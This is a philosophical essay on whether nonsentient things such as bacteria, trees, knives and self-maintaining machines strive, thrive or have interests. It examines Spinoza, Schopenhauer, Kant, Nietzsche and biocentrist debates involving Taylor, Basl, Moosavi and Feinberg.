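"In so far as it is in itself" roughly means leaving aside whatever acts on the thing from outside. Della Rocca, in *Perseverance, Power, and Eternity*, explains that to strive, in Spinoza's sense, is to do something unless external causes prevent it. A moving body strives to keep moving simply because it will go on until something stops it. Striving does not require a mind, so rocks and tables strive, as dogs do.

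Even if propositions 4 and 5 are true, proposition 6 does not follow. Lin credits this objection to Leibniz in *Spinoza's Metaphysics of Desire*. A thing that would last if left alone might still not resist an attack, just as a sandcastle does not resist the tide. A thing might also be active in ways that do not affect whether it survives.

Lin thinks the remark about God's power supplies a better argument. Many seventeenth-century philosophers believed that a cause passes some of its own nature to its effects. If particular things are effects of a power that exists and acts of itself, they should have some of that power too, which would explain why they actively resist destruction. But this argument depends on Spinoza's God and on a view of causation that few people hold today. Someone who rejects both can still say that bacteria strive, but needs another reason, such as that they rebuild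 themselves.

### Things that seem to destroy themselves

Della Rocca defends Spinoza against the objection that a burning candle appears to bring about its own end. He replies that somebody had to light the candle, and being lit is no part of what a candle is. Likewise, somebody had to set the time bomb. He then considers a harder case, an "essential time bomb" whose nature is to exist for exactly 15 minutes. He answers that something more powerful could always keep it going for longer, so its nature alone cannot determine when it ends.

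This answer does not seem enough, because on Della Rocca's own account, a body strives to keep moving even though something else could stop it. By the same reasoning, the essential time bomb would strive to end after 15 minutes even though something else could preserve it.

Some real things are somewhat like this bomb. A carbon-14 nucleus decays without any outside trigger, and about half of any sample is gone after 5,730 years. A female octopus typically guards her eggs, stops eating and dies around the time they hatch. In 1977 the biologist Jerome Wodinsky reported that brooding females whose optic glands he removed left their eggs, began to eat again and lived much longer. The glands are a normal part of the octopus, but a follower of Spinoza could say that their secretions are external to her essence. If every cause of death counts as external to the essence, though, wherever it comes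 from, proposition 4 holds only because no possible case could count against it.

Spinoza's treatment of suicide raises the same worry. In Part 4 of the *Ethics*, he insists that nobody kills himself from the necessity of his own nature. Another person may physically force him, he may obey a tyrant's order to escape a greater evil, as Seneca did, or hidden external causes may so disorder his imagination and body that he takes on a nature contrary to his old one. This last explanation fits some mental illness well, because depression can change what a person wants, and recovery can bring the old wishes back.

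It fits less well with a dying woman who, after months of calm thought, refuses a treatment that would prolong her life. Her disease may be an external cause, but her decision seems to come from her own understanding of her situation. MacLean-Evans argues in *External Conditions, Internal Rationality* that one can plausibly read Spinoza as holding both that external conditions cause suicides and that some suicides are rational, which would mean that reason does not always favour the longer life.

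### Appetite and desire

In a note to proposition 9, Spinoza calls striving "will" when he relates it to the mind alone and "appetite" when he relates it to the mind and body together. He defines desire as "appetite with consciousness thereof", and later adds that a person's appetite remains the same whether or not the person is conscious of it. Someone who eats more in winter without noticing therefore has the same appetite as someone who notices, but only the second person has a desire.

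In the same note, Spinoza holds that we judge things good because we strive for them, not the other way round. If so, a system could strive without being able to judge anything. It also doesn't need to picture a future goal in order to strive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (2001) gives the example of someone reaching for coffee. On Spinoza's view, her striving pushes her towards the cup, though it may seem to her that the joy she expects pulls her there. She is conscious of wanting the coffee but largely ignorant of what makes her want it.

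An unaware bacterium would therefore have striving but no desire. It is harder to say whether it would have a will, because Spinoza applies that word only to minds. He also believed that every body has a corresponding idea, so that everything is animate to some degree, and he attributed appetites to insects. Someone who accepts all this could credit a bacterium with a very dim will. Otherwise, one can follow Lin, who points out that Spinoza's definitions also allow striving to belong to a body alone. In that case the bacterium has no will in Spinoza's sense, only the striving that a stone also has.

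### Schopenhauer's blind will

Schopenhauer, in *The World as Will and Idea* (1818), also applied the word "will" to stones. He begins with the two ways a person knows her own body. When she raises her arm, she can see it move as she would any other object, but she also knows the movement from the inside, as an act of will. Schopenhauer argues that the act of will and the movement are a single event known in two ways, rather than cause and effect.

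Schopenhauer argues that a person knows everything except her own body only from the outside. Either her body alone has an inner side and the rest of the world consists of phantoms, or other things also have an inner nature like the will she finds in herself. He admits that nobody can refute the first view, but says anyone who seriously held it would need a cure, not a refutation. He concludes that the force that draws a stone to the earth is will in its inner nature.

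He calls it insane to think that the stone has a motive. In his view, knowledge and motives belong to how will appears in animals and people, not to will itself. Digestion and growth are therefore as much will as walking is, and he describes teeth, throat and bowels as "objectified hunger". A plant's growth is also will, acting blindly. In his later supplements to the book, he describes nature as whatever acts without the help of intellect, and thinks its achievements make human ones look like bungling.

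The obvious objection to using "will" this way is that the word loses its meaning. When the woman raises her arm, she has some sense of what she is doing, and usually of why. Without the aim, the motive and the feeling of effort, it is unclear what she would still recognise as will. Schopenhauer anticipated this objection and replied that he was naming a whole genus after its most important species. He added that it is better to explain force by will, which we know directly, than will by force, which we only infer. But knowing our own will can help us understand gravity only if gravity shares the features we know, and his broader use of "will" leaves most of them out.

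Schopenhauer's argument also leaves out the possibility that a stone has an inner nature that is neither will nor anything else we have encountered. He says that we know of nothing besides will and idea and cannot even think of anything else, but there may be things we cannot think of.

Even if Schopenhauer is right, his concept of will applies to everything, so we cannot use it to distinguish a bacterium from a marble. Nagel found much the same fault in an overly broad use of "goal". The bacterium's will would also not really be its own, because Schopenhauer held that will in itself is one and undivided, and that separate individuals exist only in the world as it appears to us. In a section that Early Modern Texts titles "Will as purposeless", he adds that the will as a whole has no final aim. A bacterium could therefore express this kind of will without seeking to do well for itself.

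### Kant's rational will

Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), defines will as the capacity to determine oneself to act in accordance with the conception of certain laws, and holds that only rational beings have it. A marble rolls in accordance with the law of gravity but has no conception of that law. A shopkeeper who refuses to overcharge a child because she thinks every customer should pay the same price has to grasp that rule, see that it applies to the child, and act for that reason.

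This definition excludes bacteria and trees. It also excludes the rat that presses a lever less once its food disgusts it, since the rat represents an outcome but presumably not a principle. Kant still distinguished rats from objects such as marbles, because he allowed animals a power of choice determined by impulses. He wanted his account of will to explain how a moral law can bind someone, and leaving rats out is reasonable for that purpose.

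The definition is too narrow for a will to thrive. A one-year-old struggling to reach her bottle is not acting on any conception of a law, yet it would be strange to conclude that she has no will to live or to grow. Spinoza's striving and Schopenhauer's will are too broad, since both include stones. "A will to thrive" must mean something between these extremes to be informative when applied to a bacterium, and defining it requires an account of thriving.

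### Lasting and doing well

A houseplant in a dim hallway may survive for ten years with a few pale leaves. On a windowsill, the same plant would grow, flower and replace a broken stem. It would persist, or continue to exist, in both places, but it would thrive, or do well as the kind of plant it is, only on the windowsill. If it flowered there for two summers and then died in a frost, it would have thrived more than in the hallway but persisted for less time.

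Spinoza separates persisting from thriving in the preface to Part 4 of the Ethics. A thing becomes more perfect when its power of acting increases, he writes, not because it has existed for longer. He defines pleasure as the passage to greater perfection. The power must also belong to the thing's own nature. Changing a horse into a man would destroy the horse as completely as changing it into an insect, so a horse cannot thrive by turning into something more intelligent.

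The range of things that a system can do seems a better guide to its thriving than its independence from external things. According to Della Rocca, a thing's power of acting grows as it comes to depend less on external things in producing some effect. When a stone flies out of a sling, for example, its movement starts to depend more on the stone's own motion and less on the sling. But many trees grow better with fungi on their roots, which supply minerals in exchange for sugar. Such a tree depends more on other organisms and can also do more. Spinoza himself says that we can never do without external things, and that two individuals of the same nature are twice as powerful together as either is alone.

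Della Rocca used to think that only human beings and similarly complex things strive to increase their power, because they can foresee threats and gather power to meet them. He now thinks that everything does. He argues that if a thing's nature could hold its power at a fixed level, there would be no principled reason why its nature could not also reduce that power, even to zero, which proposition 4 rules out.

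The newer argument is hard to accept because staying the same is different from getting worse. A savings account that pays no interest still holds the same amount. The older answer seems too narrow, since gathering power does not require foresight. A maple stores starch in summer and uses it to grow leaves the following spring, though it presumably foresees nothing. Unaware things can become able to do more, but we have to look at each one to find out whether its activity tends that way.

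### Nietzsche and the salmon

In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche argued that physiologists were wrong to treat self-preservation as the basic drive of living things. He thought that a living thing seeks above all to discharge its strength, and that self-preservation is only one of the most frequent indirect results. He called the instinct of self-preservation a superfluous purpose and blamed it on Spinoza's inconsistency, presumably because Spinoza had denied that nature has purposes. This is not entirely fair, since Spinoza's striving drives a thing without aiming at a future state. Pericas (2015) opens a thesis on suicide in Spinoza with a related line from *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, in which life esteems many things more highly than life itself.

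Some behaviour fits Nietzsche's view. Foals gallop around a field when nothing is chasing them, and stags risk serious injury in fights they could avoid. But a hibernating dormouse spends months using as little energy as it can. Nietzsche could say it is saving its strength to discharge later, but that reply would fit almost any behaviour. Discharging strength is also different from thriving. A person having a seizure may exert enormous force but is not thriving. Even if Nietzsche is right that living things do not chiefly seek to last, it does not follow that they seek to thrive.

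Animals that die in reproducing give stronger evidence against the view that living things seek above all to preserve themselves. Sockeye salmon stop eating when they return to fresh water, swim upstream on their stored reserves and die within weeks of spawning. Salmon castrated before maturity can live years longer. Natural selection can explain this pattern, because it favours traits that leave more descendants, even if those traits shorten the animal's life. The salmon do not clearly support Nietzsche either, since they use their strength to reach one place and spawn there, rather than simply using it up.

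It is unclear whether a salmon is thriving when it spawns. One might say that spawning is what a healthy salmon does, so a castrated fish misses an important part of a salmon's life however long it survives. One might also say that the salmon uses up its body for its offspring and is worse off for it. The fish's behaviour fits both descriptions. It shows that the salmon's activity is not organised only around survival, but reproduction may be a separate end from the salmon's own thriving.

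### What pursuing one's thriving requires

A more useful case is an organism that could last by doing very little, but does more when it can. When food runs out, *Bacillus subtilis* can form spores, which do not grow, move or divide. A spore can survive heat and drought that would kill an active cell, and lie dormant for many years. When certain nutrients appear, receptors in the spore trigger germination, and it soon loses most of its protection and becomes an active cell again. If only lasting mattered, staying a spore would often be better.

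The spore suggests three conditions for saying that a system pursues its own thriving:

1. There is a difference between its doing more and fewer of the things that its kind can do, and we can describe this difference without mentioning how long it lasts.
2. Its own activity tends to take it from fewer to more, despite some disturbances, even when it could last as long or longer without the change.
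3. What it gains supports its own further activity, and not only a user or its offspring.

A candle flame that spreads to the curtains fails the first condition, because a larger flame does the same thing on a larger scale. Bruckner's self-driving car charges and repairs itself, but this only keeps it as it was, so it fails the second condition. A tree that bends out of a forest towards the light seems to pass, since the extra light feeds the growth of new leaves, roots and wood. A cancer cell may pass too. When short of oxygen, it can release signals that draw blood vessels towards it, and these feed its growth even if this eventually kills the body.

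The spore is an imperfect example because its germination is hard to separate from reproduction. Selection presumably favoured germination because spores that never germinated left no descendants. The active cell also soon divides, after which it is hard to say whether the original cell still exists, so the third condition holds only briefly. A tree separates its own growth from reproduction more clearly, since it may grow for decades before it produces any seed.

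None of the three conditions requires awareness. A system that meets them has something more specific than Spinoza's striving, since a stone strives in his sense but does not meet them. The system need not have desire in Spinoza's sense or will in Kant's. One could reasonably call what it has a will to thrive, provided that "will" implies no feeling or choice. "Thriving" ordinarily implies that the system is better off, but the conditions establish only that it comes to do more.

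## From having ends to having interests

Most people would say that light is good for a tree that bends out of the shade towards it. Some environmental philosophers think this is literally true. In 1978 Kenneth Goodpaster pointed to plants' "obvious tendencies to maintain and heal themselves" as a reason to think they have interests. Paul Taylor, in a 1986 book, called each organism a teleological centre of life that pursues its own good in its own way. Both are biocentrists, meaning they believe that every living thing matters morally because it has a good of its own.

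Moosavi calls their reasoning the Function Argument and reduces it to a premise and a conclusion:

1. All living organisms are goal-directed, functionally organised systems.
2. So all living organisms have a good of their own.

For example, the function of a tree's roots is to absorb water. Watering the tree in a drought lets them do this, so it is good for the tree, and pouring acid on them is bad for it. A sceptic might say that "good for the tree" is a metaphor, or that it only expresses what the gardener wants. Defenders of the argument answer that the roots would have this function even if nobody wanted the tree. According to the university lecture notes *Paul Taylor*, we can adopt an organism's point of view by judging whether events benefit or harm it. On this view, a bulldozer that crushes a tree's roots harms the tree, even though the tree feels no pain.

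The conclusion is about what is good for organisms, but the premise does not mention anything good. Gene Spitler objected that Taylor was factually wrong to say that organisms pursue their own good, a charge Taylor rejected in *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983). Salmon lend some support to Spitler's objection, since their last journey allows them to reproduce but kills them. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain how an organism's functions determine what is good for it.

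### Natural selection as a source of ends

Darwin explained how organisms could be well adapted without anyone planning them, so talk of their purposes can seem out of date. Many biocentrists answer with the selected-effect account, on which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved it. Suppose some bushes in a valley have long thorns. Deer eat fewer of their leaves, so these bushes produce more seeds, and their seedlings inherit the thorns. After many generations, nearly every bush has them. The thorns also catch tufts of wool from passing sheep, but this never affected how many seeds a bush produced. The function of the thorns is therefore to keep deer away, not to catch wool. If a bush grows thorns too soft to stop a deer, they malfunction, because they fail to do what explains why the bushes have thorns.

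Gary Varner defended a theory of biological interests based on natural selection in 1998. Moosavi considers John Basl's version, in his book *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), the best developed. It rests on two definitions:

1. X is good for a nonsentient organism O if and only if X promotes one of O's ends, and bad for O if and only if X frustrates one of them.
2. O has E as an end if and only if, in the ancestral population from which O descends, there was selection for E at the level of individual organisms.

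Keeping deer away is one of a thorn bush's ends, so a disease that softens its thorns is bad for it. The words "at the level of individual organisms" matter because selection can also favour a gene that harms the organism carrying it. Some genes in fission yeast make a poison that kills spores and an antidote that protects only the spores that inherit the gene. Such a gene can spread even though a parent cell with one copy may lose half its spores. On Basl's definition, killing those spores is not one of the parent's ends.

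Basl wants an account of interests to rest on objective facts and not to reduce an organism's good to anyone else's. The history of selection seems to meet both demands, since it does not depend on what people want from a bush. He also wants to explain why that good is good for the organism itself. He answers that the ends belong to the organism, and that realising ends seems, intuitively, good for whatever has them.

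The definitions give odd results when an organism's surroundings change. Snowshoe hares turn white in winter, which hides them in snow but makes them easy to see when the snow comes late. Selection favoured turning white, so by these definitions a drug that kept a hare brown in a snowless winter would frustrate one of the hare's ends and be bad for it, even if the drug saved its life. Basl could reply that the drug also promotes a broader end, such as staying hidden or surviving. But then the drug would be both good and bad for the hare, and the definitions give no way to weigh one end against another.

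The salmon raises the same difficulty. Spawning promotes one of the salmon's ends but frustrates another, survival, so by these definitions it is both good and bad for the fish. The definitions do not settle whether the salmon is better off for having spawned.

A third difficulty is that, on these definitions, nothing can be good or bad for an organism with no ancestors. If a perfect copy of *E. coli* came together by chance, an antibiotic would burst its wall just as it bursts the walls of other bacteria. The definitions imply that only the other bacteria would be worse off, and it is hard to believe that having ancestors makes this difference.

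### Knives, computers and the problem of scope

Most critics have concentrated on a different problem, which philosophers call the problem of scope. Moosavi gives the example of a chef's knife, which also has a functional organisation. Its curved blade lets it rock on a board, and its edge is sharp enough for fine cuts. If functional organisation is enough for having interests, the knife seems to have them too, and leaving it in a damp sink would be bad for the knife itself. Many philosophers, including Feinberg, who denies that plants have interests, regard this result as absurd and reject the argument.

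Frederik Kaufman argued in 1994 that if trees have interests, machines do too, and that having interests requires the capacity for preferences. Attfield (1995), in *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value*, answers that this capacity is sufficient for having interests but not necessary, because the capacity for health is also sufficient. By this standard, trees would have interests and knives would not, since a knife can be in good condition but cannot be healthy. A critic could still ask why health benefits a tree when good condition does not benefit a knife, and using different words for the two does not explain this.

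Varner answered that natural selection produces the functions of organisms, whereas designers' intentions produce those of artefacts. Moosavi objects that Varner does not explain why only natural selection gives a thing a good of its own. Kent Dunnington, reviewing Basl's *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, adds that if deliberate design could not create ends, a biocentrist would have to say that plants designed by God had none. Synthetic organisms, which biologists design and build, are also a problem for Varner's view. If the chemists' copy of *E. coli* has no interests because chemists made it, then starving it is not bad for it, even though starving an identical cell from someone's gut is bad for that cell.

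For this reason Sune Holm, in *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology* (2012), prefers to base interests on the organisational account, which defines functions by their contribution to present self-maintenance. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, agrees that philosophers must reconsider the supposed difference between organisms and artefacts because of synthetic organisms, but he rejects that difference and keeps selection as the source of ends.

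### Borrowed goals

Taylor had proposed a seemingly more natural way to exclude machines. He held that a machine's goals are derivative, because they come from human purposes, whereas a living thing's goals are original. The lecture notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* apply this to a guided missile, which steers towards a target but has no welfare.

Basl and Ronald Sandler reply that "derivative" could mean two things, neither of which prevents a thing from having interests. It could mean that the thing exists only because it is useful to somebody else. Basl's *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* (2014) gives the example of a field of corn, which farmers plant for their own use. A drought would be bad for the corn even if the farmers had abandoned the field. Similarly, breeders may produce a sheep for its wool, but breaking its legs would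 still be bad for the sheep.

"Derivative" could also mean that we cannot explain a thing's goals without mentioning someone else's intentions. Basl imagines strongly influencing his child's choice of career. A full explanation of the child's ambitions would have to mention Basl's intentions, but a promotion would still benefit the child. He adds that the evolution of dogs, and probably of many plants, also depended on the intentions of other creatures. If this kind of dependence ruled out interests, many organisms would have none.

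The examples show that a useful thing, or one whose goals come from other people, can still have interests, but they do not show that a machine has any. The child has feelings and wishes, and the sheep can suffer, so both have interests for reasons that do not apply to a knife. The corn is a better comparison, but many people who doubt that machines have interests also doubt that corn does. Basl can accept this, because he claims only that if nonsentient organisms have interests based on their organisation, mere machines have them too. By "mere machines" he means machines that cannot have attitudes, such as liking or minding something. His claim could be true even if neither corn nor computers have interests.

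### Interests that carry no moral weight

Basl accepts that artefacts have interests. He thinks this seems absurd because people assume we would then owe something to our corkscrews, but that does not follow. He calls interests based on a thing's ends "teleo interests" and argues that they generally have no moral significance. A tree's interests are of the same kind, so they carry no moral weight either. He therefore agrees with biocentrists that trees have a good of their own but denies that this makes them matter morally.

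In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, Basl gives two reasons for ignoring the interests of machines in practice. First, people mostly use machines as their designers intended, which promotes the machines' ends. Second, he holds that legitimate psychological interests always take priority over teleo interests when the two conflict. For example, a man who does not want children does nothing wrong by having a vasectomy, even though it frustrates an end of his reproductive organs. Basl also imagines biologists who could learn something important about the origins of plant life by growing a million trees and then destroying them. He thinks this would be permissible if it had no other bad effects.

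Even if Basl is right about the million trees, the case does not show that a tree's interests have no moral weight. Suppose each tree's interest in survival has weight *w*, the weights add up, and the knowledge is worth *K*. The experiment is permissible if 1,000,000*w* is less than *K*, so *w* could be anything below a millionth of *K*. To show that *w* is zero, Basl needs a case in which nothing else is at stake.

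In his later book, Basl describes the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining artefacts before she dies. He thinks she has no obligation to spare them, and Moosavi finds this plausible. But Moosavi points out that this could be because artefacts have no interests at all, and that Basl does not satisfactorily explain why interests of this kind should count for nothing. Basl's case adapts an older one in which the last man considers wiping out all the remaining nonsentient life, and many people think this would be wrong. They may be responding to the loss of beauty or of whole species rather than to the interests of individual trees. Still, people react differently to the two cases, so Basl cannot simply apply a judgement about artefacts to trees.

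He also considers a parasitic plant and its host, whose conflict involves only teleo interests. He replies that once a person asks whether to intervene, that person's own psychological interests are usually at stake and take priority. But someone walking past a tree with a parasite on it might have no preference about removing the parasite and lose nothing by doing so. If the tree's interest had any weight at all, it could at least settle what to do in that case.

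Dunnington presents Basl's conclusion as a dilemma for biocentrists. They can deny that nonsentient organisms have a welfare, or they can base that welfare on selection and accept that corkscrews have one too. Dunnington suggests that a religious biocentrist might escape by holding that only things God selected for some purpose have a welfare. Moosavi tries to escape without appealing to God, by giving a different account of functions.

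### A stick in a stream and a population of crystals

Moosavi thinks Basl's argument goes wrong in moving from a history of selection to ends, and again in moving from ends to interests. Against the first move, she uses two examples from Bedau's *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?* (1991). In one, a stick floating down a river brushes against a rock and creates a backwash that pins it there. The stick keeps creating the backwash because it is there, but nobody would say it is there in order to create the backwash.

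The stick is a good objection to any theory on which a thing has an end whenever one of its effects explains why it persists. It is less troubling for Basl, because a single stick has no ancestors and has not undergone selection. Bedau's other example, simple molecules that replicate, such as the crystals that form clay, is harder for him to dismiss. Suppose a crystal grows by copying the pattern of its existing layers, including any faults, and broken pieces start new crystals. If one fault makes crystals break more often into pieces that can grow, crystals with that fault may become more common. The crystals vary, inherit faults and leave different numbers of copies depending on their type, which is all that natural selection needs.

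If a history of selection were enough for an end, breaking would be an end of these crystals. Basl's definition covers only organisms, but he extends the same treatment to corkscrews and computers, so he needs another reason to exclude crystals. He could instead accept that the crystals have ends and interests, as he does for corkscrews. Moosavi replies that one can define "end" so that crystals have ends, but that it is then unclear why reaching such an end should benefit anything.

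Her other criticism is that the thing with an end need not be the thing that benefits. Eyes are for seeing, but seeing benefits the person and not the eyes. The purpose of an exercise routine may be to make someone fitter, but nobody thinks the routine is better off when it succeeds. Basl's claim that realising ends is good for whatever has them seems right for an organism, but it fails for organs and activities. Requiring selection at the level of the organism may keep a heart from having interests, but it does not explain why the organism benefits and the heart does not.

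*Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* reports a related objection, that teleo interests are only goods relative to an end. Petrol is good for burning down a house, but this does not imply that anyone is better off. If "water is good for the tree" means only that water promotes survival and reproduction, it may likewise be true without implying anything about the tree's welfare. Basl replies that even if these goods do contribute to welfare, they do not matter in practice. That protects his conclusion about morality but does not show that trees have a welfare.

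Moosavi traces all these failures to the assumption that facts about causes alone can establish that something is good for a thing. A trait's past effects may explain why an organism has it, but they do not show that having those effects again would benefit anyone. She argues that the organisational account has the same problem, because it gives no reason to think a system's continued existence is good.

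### Functions that presuppose a beneficiary

Her alternative starts from a different theory of function, which Bedau and Peter McLaughlin defend. On this theory, to say that a heart has the function of pumping blood is already to say that pumping benefits someone or something. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but this is not their function because it does no good. Larry Wright, whose work in 1973 inspired the selected-effect account, has since accepted a view of this kind. Moosavi uses it to rebuild the argument:

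1. Living organisms are goal-directed and functionally organised.
2. To ascribe a function is to presuppose a beneficiary, which has a good of its own and gains when the function succeeds.
3. Some functions of an organism's parts do not depend on the ends or interests of anything outside the organism.
4. The beneficiary of those functions cannot be outside the organism, so it must be the organism itself.
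5. So all living organisms have a good of their own.

On this version, functions are evidence that something with interests already exists, but they do not create those interests.

It also explains in what sense an artefact's goals are derivative. A car can carry people, make a noise and pollute the air, but only carrying people is its function, because that is what people want from it. Moosavi ties the function to what people want, not to their having caused the car to exist. If an identical object popped into existence in a world without people, it could still roll down a road, but there would be nothing it was supposed to do. A Merino sheep has some ends that depend on us and others that do not. Its long wool has the function of providing textiles only because people want them, but its heart would still have the function of pumping blood if people lost all interest in wool.

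This is a better account of borrowed goals than the two that Basl and Sandler criticise. The corn in the abandoned field came from farmers who wanted to use it, but its roots have a function independent of the farmers' purposes. So whether the corn has interests depends on whether the rest of the argument works.

### Testing the premises

Hardly anyone would deny the first premise, that organisms are functionally organised, as long as "functionally" has its usual meaning in biology. But biologists may use the word in more than one way, and the argument works only if its meaning stays the same throughout. If a root's function is just the effect for which selection preserved it, the first premise is true, but nothing follows about a beneficiary. If a function must benefit something with a good of its own, the second premise, about beneficiaries, is true by definition, but the first becomes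 controversial, because a sceptic can deny that a tree's roots have functions in that sense.

This is the most serious form of the charge of circularity. Moosavi accepts that the charge has some basis but thinks it fails. Philosophers of biology argue about functions largely for reasons that have nothing to do with the moral status of plants, so someone could accept the theory on those grounds and then find that it commits them to plants having interests. The theory also doesn't specify who the beneficiary is, so that has to be established in the argument.

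Her reply is fair. An argument can be useful even if everyone who accepts its premises is already committed to its conclusion, since people do not always notice what they are committed to. But this argument will not persuade someone who doubts that trees have a good of their own. That person can argue in reverse that because trees have no such good, their roots have functions only in the selected-effect sense. Biology would lose little by this, because a botanist who thinks that water benefits a tree and one who thinks that it merely keeps the tree alive can make the same predictions about its growth.

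The premise that functions presuppose a beneficiary may also have counterexamples. It would be natural to say that the function of the poison in fission yeast is to kill the spores that lack the gene. The parent cell loses spores, and although the survivors may gain from having fewer competitors, the gene could spread even if they gained nothing. The only possible beneficiary would then be the gene, and few people think that a stretch of DNA has a good of its own. Moosavi could consistently reply that the poison then has no function in her sense, but she would have to accept that biologists sometimes explain a trait by what it is for without presupposing that anyone benefits.

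Presupposing something does not make it true, either. A child who says that rocks are pointed so that animals can scratch themselves wrongly presupposes that the points exist for the animals' benefit. People may be similarly mistaken when they say that roots are for feeding a tree. Moosavi thinks that if biological explanations do need an irreducible notion of value, we should be open to accepting it as part of our scientific understanding. That seems reasonable, but whether they need it is still disputed.

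It is easier to defend the claim that some of an organism's functions do not depend on outside interests. Removing people from the world would not change what a lion's teeth are for. Some parts of an organism do serve other organisms, as when a wasp makes an oak grow a gall that shelters the wasp's larva. But the premise is only that some functions are independent, and the oak's roots would absorb water for the oak even if there were no wasps.

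It is less clear that the beneficiary must then be the organism. Someone who thinks that adaptations ultimately serve genes would say that the genes benefit, not the organism as a whole. Moosavi has a good answer, which is that genes, like hearts, have functions in the life of the organism. This suggests that their ends are derivative too. She cites Daniel Nicholson's observation that we ascribe functions to both an artefact and its parts, but only to the parts of an organism, unless people also use the organism for something. We don't ask what a wild oak is for, for example, which suggests that when we ascribe functions to its parts, we treat the oak as what ultimately benefits. As before, this is evidence of how we think about oaks, not proof that they benefit.

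### A machine built only to keep itself running

Cars and knives are easy for Moosavi to exclude because people want something from them besides their continued existence. A harder case would be a machine on the Moon that runs on sunlight, wipes dust from its panels and makes replacements for its worn parts. It has no other task. Its builder wanted only that it should keep running, and she has since died. The main versions of the argument treat it differently:

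| Version | Wild oak | Chemists' copy of *E. coli* | Chef's knife | Machine on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varner | Has interests | None | None | None |
| Basl | Has interests | Has interests | Has interests | Has interests |
| Moosavi | Has interests | Has interests | None | Unclear |

Varner's theory excludes the machine because a designer, not natural selection, gave its parts their functions. If such machines copied themselves imperfectly for long enough, natural selection could act on them, and their distant descendants might qualify even if they worked much as the original does. Basl's view includes the machine because its builder selected its parts to keep it running. Bruckner would probably also say it has interests, since he thinks his self-driving car does.

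Moosavi's answer depends on whether any of the machine's functions are independent of its builder's ends. One can argue that none are. The wiper's function is to clean the panels because the builder wanted the machine to run, so she is the one who benefits, as a driver is with a car. If an identical machine had formed by chance, its wiper would still remove dust, but on Moosavi's view it would not be supposed to.

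But one could say something similar about the chemists' bacterium. Suppose the chemists also wanted only for it to stay alive. Moosavi would say that its membrane has a function that does not depend on what they wanted, because the membrane helps keep the bacterium alive. The wiper helps keep the machine running in much the same way. We need to know what people want in order to identify the car's function as carrying passengers rather than making noise, but we can identify the wiper's contribution as wiping dust rather than squeaking without mentioning the builder.

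Moosavi could reply that causally contributing to a thing's continued existence gives a part a function only if continued existence is good for the thing. But then we would have to know whether running is good for the machine before we could tell whether its parts have functions of their own, and the argument was supposed to derive interests from functions. The bacterium is alive and the machine is not, but that does not explain why life makes the difference. Moosavi acknowledges that the argument cannot independently establish which things have interests. It therefore neither clearly excludes the machine nor shows that the machine has interests.

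## The case that interests require awareness

On Feinberg's view, neither the machine on the Moon nor a wild oak has any interests, because neither of them wants anything. Feinberg came to this view while asking which beings could have rights. He argued that a being with rights must be something that others can represent and that can itself benefit, so it must have interests. He then argued that interests require a mind:

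1. Interests consist of desires and aims.
2. Desires and aims presuppose something like belief.
3. Mindless creatures have nothing like belief.
4. So mindless creatures have no interests.

A dog that wants a cupboard door open in order to get biscuits must at least expect an open door to lead to biscuits. Feinberg counts this "brute expectation" as a primitive relative of belief, even if the dog cannot put it into words. The rat that presses a lever less once its food disgusts it would probably meet this standard, because it seems to expect the food to follow the press.

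The dog's liking for biscuits need not rest on any further belief. Feinberg imagines a creature that came into existence "wound up" to pursue something, and he denies that such a propensity would be a desire. He also denies that a longing for something unknown would be a desire, although he allows that it might be a primitive form of consciousness. The dog's liking for biscuits differs from a mere propensity because it works together with what the dog expects of cupboards, whereas an oak's tendency to grow towards the light does not work together with any expectations. The second premise is therefore plausible, at least for desires.

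Feinberg thinks things can be good or bad for a being without its knowing about them. He imagines that someone spreads lies about him in a remote part of the country and that he never finds out. He thinks the lies injure him because he has an interest in his reputation as well as in not being upset. If he had no interest in his reputation, he argues, learning of the lies would not upset him. He thinks such an interest can even survive its owner's death. But the owner cares about his reputation, or did while alive. An oak has never cared about anything, so the example does not help to show that oaks have interests.

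### Needing and flourishing

Feinberg argues that needing water does not show that trees have interests, because "A needs X" has two senses. It can mean that A cannot reach some goal or perform some function without X, or that X is good for A, so that A would be harmed by going without it. A car needs petrol only in the first sense, since it cannot run without petrol but is not harmed by an empty tank. A hungry child needs a meal in both senses. Feinberg thinks that trees, like cars, have needs only in the first sense. They cannot grow without sunshine, but on his view this matters only if somebody has an interest in their growing.

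The distinction is useful, but it does not show that trees need things only in the sense that cars do. According to Feinberg, only a being with interests can need something in the sense that involves harm, so we must know whether trees have interests before we can say in which sense they need water. He adds that plants get their functions from human interests. This is true of a hedge that marks a boundary, but defenders of the argument from biological function point out that an oak's roots absorb water for the oak whatever anyone wants.

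Feinberg also tries to explain why people say that plants flourish. The word first meant bearing flowers, and people later applied it by analogy to human lives. A person flourishes when her interests advance together and give rise to new ones. Feinberg thinks it is a mistake to carry this meaning back to plants, as though a flowering plant also had advancing interests. He points out that gardeners make a bush flourish by pinching off its dead flowers before they set seed. This produces more flowers, which pleases the gardener, but it frustrates the bush's own propensity to make seeds. He concludes that it is our interest in the bush that thrives.

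Weeds are a problem for this explanation, because people say that weeds flourish when nobody wants them to. Feinberg concedes this in a footnote, but calls such talk either irony or a metaphor that treats weeds like prosperous businessmen. Yet a botanist who reports that Japanese knotweed flourishes on railway embankments seems to mean literally that it grows fast and spreads. Her remark shows that we can judge a plant to be flourishing without consulting our own interests. The pruned bush shows only that we sometimes do consult them. The botanist's remark does not prove that knotweed has interests, since growing fast may not be good for it in any sense that matters.

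### Unconscious drives and latent tendencies

Feinberg's explanation of why the Taj Mahal has no interests fits poorly with what he says about plants. He says that mere things have no "conative life", by which he means not only conscious wishes and hopes but also urges, unconscious drives and goals, latent tendencies, directions of growth and natural fulfilments. He calls all of these conations and says that interests must somehow be made out of them. An oak has a direction of growth, and an acorn has a latent tendency to become an oak. Feinberg also says that plants are not mere things, because they have inherited propensities that determine how they grow. Plants therefore seem to have some of the conations that he says make up interests.

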